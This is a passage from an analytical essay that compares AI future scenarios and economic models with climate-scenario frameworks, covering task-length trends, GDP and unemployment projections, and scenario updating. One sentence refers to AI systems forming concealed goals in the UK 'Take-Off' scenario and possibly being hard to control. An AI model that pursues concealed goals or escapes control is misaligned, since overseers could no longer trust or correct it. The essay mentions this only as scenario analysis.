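Taken literally, the rule implies tasks of unlimited length in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one-month tasks because they think the measure loses its meaning beyond that. They call the 10 percent speedup per doubling relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 percent faster than the last, and in 2034 if each were 3 percent faster.

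These extrapolations were one input, alongside a literature review and interviews with nine experts. Each of the four trajectories has two variants. For the first three, the variants change the mix of abilities. In one, for example, AI progresses quickly but remains poor at learning from experience. The variants of the fastest trajectory describe AI at or above human level on every indicator. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, but they report that the experts expected something in line with the "slows" and "continues" trajectories.

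### Models that turn assumptions into numbers

The OECD trajectories contain no figures for income or employment. Climate researchers use integrated assessment models to quantify their scenarios, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the same term for its model of AI and the economy.

GATE has three modules that form a loop. The first converts investment into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can automate and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates economic output, part of which goes back into AI investment. Users can change assumptions such as how much computing full automation requires, how easily AI can replace human work and how costly it is to build new capacity quickly.

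GATE is simple in places where AI scenarios tend to differ most. A single planner makes every investment decision to maximize the long-run value of consumption, so there are no competing companies or countries. Workers who lose their tasks to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, the creation of new kinds of work and productivity growth from research unrelated to AI. Because users choose their own settings, two teams using GATE can assume quite different futures.

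*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, supplies three standard settings. Its model covers the US economy up to the start of 2030. It exposes only cognitive occupations to AI (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62 percent of workers.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
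|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of job search in the other occupational group, relative to one's own | 17% | 8% | 4% |
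| Share of the hiring shortfall outside cognitive work that employers close each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
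| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The results vary so widely because the first three assumptions are multiplied together. Korinek and colleagues express the productivity gain as a logarithm (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), and the products are 0.012, 0.054 and 0.24. Each assumption is at most three times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but their product is 20 times as high, and so is the effect on GDP. Growth of 15 percent also supports Carlsen's concern about the climate pathways, because average world income grows by only about 3 percent a year even in SSP5. The two figures cover different places and periods, but a few years of 15 percent growth in a large economy would take it well outside the range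 that the SSP economists considered.

Korinek and colleagues group their assumptions into two dimensions: how quickly AI advances and how disruptive a given amount of it is for workers. The climate matrix similarly separates the amount of warming from a society's ability to cope with it. In the three main scenarios, however, faster AI always comes with greater disruption. One extra run breaks this pairing by combining the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's levels of automation, new tasks and job-search difficulty. It also makes capital slower to expand. In this run, GDP still rises by 7.2 percent, but total labour income falls, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gains.

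Economic assumptions that have little to do with AI can matter as much as the choice of scenario. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 30 percent above its no-AI path if capital can expand freely and 9 percent below it if capital expands very slowly. Under the standard setting, it rises by almost 10 percent. Unemployment among cognitive workers is 2.6 percent if their wages can fall freely, in which case they fall by more than 42 percent, and 24 percent if wages are very rigid. A single figure from the extreme scenario, such as 17.9 percent unemployment, is therefore hard to interpret without these settings.

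Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the typical answers led to outcomes close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations, which may be wrong. The model excludes advances in robotics, financial crises and catastrophic risks, all of which could matter most in the extreme case.

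### How the sets compare

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked forecasters for the probabilities of three AI scenarios, but none of the five projects below assigns probabilities to its own scenarios. CFG credits the SSPs as an inspiration, and Epoch AI uses the term "integrated assessment model". The other parallels in the last column are resemblances, and listing them does not imply that one project copied another.

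| Project | Horizon | Capability measure | Treatment of policy | Numbers supplied | Probabilities | Nearest part of the climate framework (author's comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Early 2030s | Yes-or-no milestones | Included, for example as an international agreement | Training compute and RE-Bench scores | None | SSP narratives, but with policy built in |
| Government Office for Science | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Score of 1–5 and three trajectories | UK policy excluded, foreign policy included | Scores for six uncertainties | None | Partly filled scenario matrix |
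| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Nine indicators and task lengths | One possible cause of faster or slower progress | Indicator scores and task lengths | None, but experts' expectations reported | RCPs |
| Epoch AI | No fixed scenario date | Share of tasks that AI can automate | Users can test interventions | Output, investment and automation, depending on settings | None for scenarios; optional uncertainty about automation | Integrated assessment model |
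| Korinek and colleagues | Start of 2030 | Share of tasks that AI can affect | No new policy response | GDP, wages, income shares and employment | None, but public expectations surveyed | Integrated assessment model with a no-AI reference scenario |

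## Which parts of the climate design carry over to AI, and which do not?

Climate researchers built the SSPs because studies that assume different futures are hard to compare. AI research has the same problem. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with an excellent track record ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first without any conditions and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

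- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The scenarios do not specify how widely people use AI.

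| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Average probability, superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Average probability, public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |
| Economists' median forecast: yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists' median forecast: work hours assisted by AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
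| Economists' median forecast: unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |

Under the rapid scenario, the economists also expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. The AI specialists expect growth of 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 3.5 percent.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, by contrast, the economy grows by 15.4 percent in a single year. Part of the difference arises because Karger and colleagues asked for a five-year average. Growth of 3.3 instead of 2.0 percent a year makes an economy about 6.5 percent larger after five years, while the extreme scenario makes it 32.4 percent larger than it would be without AI. This comparison is rough because the slow scenario also includes AI, but a large gap remains.

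The definitions make the gap hard to explain. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, which Korinek and colleagues leave out, yet it leads to much less growth. AI use looks similar, at about 24 percent of work hours in the survey and 30 percent of all work in the extreme scenario (60 percent of the half that AI can affect). If these figures measured the same thing, the disagreement would mostly be about how much more people produce when they use AI. But an "assisted" hour may involve very little AI, so it is unclear whether they do. The extreme scenario's productivity gain is also an assumption, whereas the economists were forecasting.

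Shared scenarios make it easier to compare forecasts from different groups. In February 2026, another expert panel used Karger and colleagues' scenarios and gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the earlier panel had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

A standard for AI capability alone would not be enough, though. Karger and colleagues split the variance in the economists' forecasts into two parts:

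total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' average outcomes

Learning which scenario will happen would remove only 5.1 percent of the variance in GDP growth for 2030. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, which lowers the figure, but a rough estimate from the medians in the table gives only 8 or 9 percent when all three scenarios are separate. Within scenarios, individual economists' uncertainty about growth accounts for 78.7 percent of the variance, and disagreement among economists accounts for another 16.1 percent.

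This split describes what economists believe, and they may be wrong about how much AI capability matters. Respondents also didn't all picture the same AI under each label. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. Even so, the result is a good argument for a second axis that describes how society uses and responds to AI.

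### Separating AI from the society around it

The UK set comes closest to having two axes, but it lacks a scenario that combines expert-level AI with good security and cooperation.

The grid below illustrates one way to fix this, though it is not a published proposal. It crosses the three UK capability trajectories with how much care governments and developers take.

| AI capability in 2030 | Governments agree on safety rules and developers have time to test | Governments and developers race, with little testing |
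|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Roughly Slow Burn | Roughly Open Frontier |
| Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Roughly Augmented Growth | No close match, since Transformation Economy combines rivalry with mostly safe systems |
| Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Missing: expert-level AI comes into use in stages, after joint testing | Take-Off |

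Comparing the scenarios across the bottom row would show the effect of the race at a constant level of capability, and comparing those down the right-hand column would show the effect of capability in a competitive world.

The columns describe care rather than safety, because safety depends partly on the technology. More careful developers might prevent AI systems from forming the concealed goals they have in Take-Off, or might find that very capable systems are hard to control however much they test them. Studies that use the grid should be able to reach either conclusion, just as the SSPs leave out climate damage so that researchers can estimate it.

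The two axes also influence each other. A race attracts investment, so expert-level AI by 2030 is probably more likely in the right-hand column. The grid still works, because each cell only has to be possible. But integrated assessment models could indicate which climate cells were infeasible, and AI researchers have no comparable model for the missing cell.

Adoption is harder to fit in because, as the Government Office for Science notes, laws, costs or public distrust could limit the use of even very capable AI. Adding high and low adoption would expand the grid from six cells to twelve, and someone would then have to choose a few for general use, as climate researchers did with their marker scenarios.

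### The search for a counterpart to radiative forcing

The rows of the climate matrix work because a watt per square metre is the same amount of energy in every study and every decade, whichever gas causes it. Well-tested physics also connects forcing to the concentrations that climate models use. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no measure with equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same difference in temperature.

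Task length, which the OECD trajectories use, is the most popular candidate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls it the "time horizon". Equal increases in task length are not equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

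The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

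The length of task that AI can complete also depends heavily on the kind of task. In the OECD trajectory where progress slows, AI in 2030 can complete mathematics tasks that take a person 17 days, but only tasks that take a person 3 hours when they involve operating a computer. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. A grid row labelled "two-day tasks" would be misleading for most other work.

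The OECD's nine indicators cover more abilities, but they are coarse and cannot measure progress beyond roughly human level. A score of 3 for creativity is also of little use in an economic model.

Computing power is the only candidate that is a physical quantity, and the GATE model already uses it. But it is an input to AI, so it resembles emissions more than forcing. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, matching the performance of a 2024 training run in 2030 would take about 1/500 of the computing power. Modellers can adjust for better algorithms, but the adjustment is an uncertain estimate.

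Economists can directly use the share of work that AI has automated, but this share also depends on wages, laws and managers, which belong on the other axis. It therefore should not define a row, just as flood losses do not define an RCP. The share of tasks that AI *could* do at human cost and reliability is a better measure, and GATE and Korinek and colleagues' model already use something close to it. It is probably the best choice for economic studies, but it would not help much in a study of cyberattacks, where a single new ability may matter more than thousands of automated office tasks.

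AI has no single measure equivalent to radiative forcing, but a standard may not need one. Climate modellers run the RCPs from emissions, concentrations and land use, and the forcing level serves mainly as a name. An AI capability trajectory could likewise have a plain name and come with several numbers. Experts would have to judge whether those numbers fit together, such as the length of tasks AI can complete and the share of work it can automate, because no physical laws keep them consistent as they do in an RCP.

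### When AI changes its own causes

The SSPs leave out climate damage, so causes in the climate framework run in one direction, from society to emissions to warming. *Climate Impacts in Scenarios* (Tebaldi, O'Neill and Byers, 2026) explains why this could matter at both ends of the range. In the highest-emissions scenarios, severe damage might shrink the economy and therefore emissions. In the lowest, drought and wildfire might destroy forests that the scenario relies on to absorb carbon.

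Nobody knows yet how strong these effects are. Tebaldi and colleagues propose that several modelling teams jointly test them. As a first step, each team would take the warming from a scenario that leaves out climate damage, use a shared formula to calculate the resulting loss of GDP, and see whether emissions change noticeably.

AI has a stronger form of the same problem, because AI systems help to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this effect. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The evidence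 is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

Climate damage may take decades to alter emissions, whereas using AI in AI research appears to have changed the pace of that research in about a year. Economic growth adds another feedback loop by paying for more computing power.

AI may also change policy. Many of Karger and colleagues' respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make governments more likely to adopt measures such as a universal basic income. A reference scenario with expert-level AI and no policy response may therefore be even less realistic than a climate scenario without climate policy, though it can still serve as a baseline.

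The RCPs suggest a partial solution. A capability trajectory can include the effect of AI on AI research without specifying what caused the progress. Researchers studying schools or unemployment can take that trajectory as given. They could then use a check like the one Tebaldi and colleagues propose to see whether their results, such as a boom in investment, contradict the trajectory they started from.

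Leaving policy out of the scenarios and testing it separately does not work for policies meant to speed up or slow down AI itself. Hobbs and colleagues list government policy among the possible reasons for slower progress, so a researcher who tests a limit on AI training against their "slows" trajectory might count the same policy twice. Leaving out one country's policies, as the UK set does, is easier for a country with little influence over the leading developers. The United States could hardly treat AI capability as independent of its own decisions.

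### How quickly events overtake AI scenarios

RCP8.5 was in use for about a decade before its emissions looked implausible, but parts of the lowest AI scenarios were out of date within months.

In the OECD's "stalls" trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a person 4 hours. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, METR's estimate was already about 12 hours, according to figures that the Government Office for Science cites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

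The latest estimate of 40 hours, a working week, is ten times the "stalls" figure and close to the "slows" figure of 48 hours for 2030. If the doubling continued, AI would pass 48 hours about a month later and reach the "continues" figure of 585 hours in early 2028. METR has changed its tasks since the OECD's starting estimate, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But even if the latest estimate is too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, it is still about 17 hours. This rules out the software part of the "stalls" trajectory, though not its low scores for robotics or social skills.

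The UK set, published in June 2026, has a similar problem. At its minimum capability score for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". In October 2026, an AI system autonomously made a breakthrough in theoretical computer science. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with *n*, the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. The new algorithm's running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input, and people helped only to improve the presentation. The result has a machine-checkable proof.

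The rest of the UK minimum has held up better. Even its slowest scenarios have AI outperforming experts where answers are easy to verify, as in mathematics, and struggling with open-ended work. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

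A scenario set needs a cautious case, so including a low scenario that turns out too low is not necessarily a mistake. The problem comes when people keep using it after that. Two of the five UK scenarios have the minimum capability score, so a department that gives all five equal attention would devote two-fifths of its effort to AI that is, in at least one respect, weaker than today's.

### Updating without losing comparability

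Frequent updates would fix outdated numbers but make old and new studies harder to compare. The Government Office for Science published its 2023 set in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later, rewriting every narrative. A table matches the old scenarios to the new ones, but a department that tested a policy against the first set would have to repeat most of the work.

METR's time horizon measurements show the same trade-off. METR has used three versions of its tasks in 20 months. It had little choice, because the best systems could already do most of the second version's tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged when releasing it. The second version added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the change, puts recent progress at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. A reader with only the old and new estimates could not tell how much of the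 increase came from faster progress and how much from different tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the original estimates for systems released up to November 2025 alongside the second version, with the data and code, so users can compare the two versions' results for the same systems. The organizers of an AI scenario set could do something similar by numbering each version and asking a few teams to run their studies on both the old and new versions. This takes time and money, and the benefit is small if only a few studies used the old version.

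At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year, so even yearly updates would soon be out of date. The five-year delay between emissions data and final climate runs would leave AI figures too old to be useful.

Climate research offers a better way to limit the damage, which is to attach results to levels of warming instead of dates. The estimates by Byers and colleagues for 1.5, 2 and 3°C of warming remain usable if the world reaches 2°C earlier than expected. Tebaldi and colleagues describe a newer tool that also sorts climate impacts by global temperature. An AI study could similarly estimate unemployment when AI can do half of all tasks at the same cost as human workers, whether that happens in 2028 or 2035. If progress speeds up, the organizers would need to change only the expected dates.

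However, the effects also depend on speed. Workers who have ten years to change occupations will fare better than workers who have two, so a study would need to state both the level AI reached and how quickly it got there.
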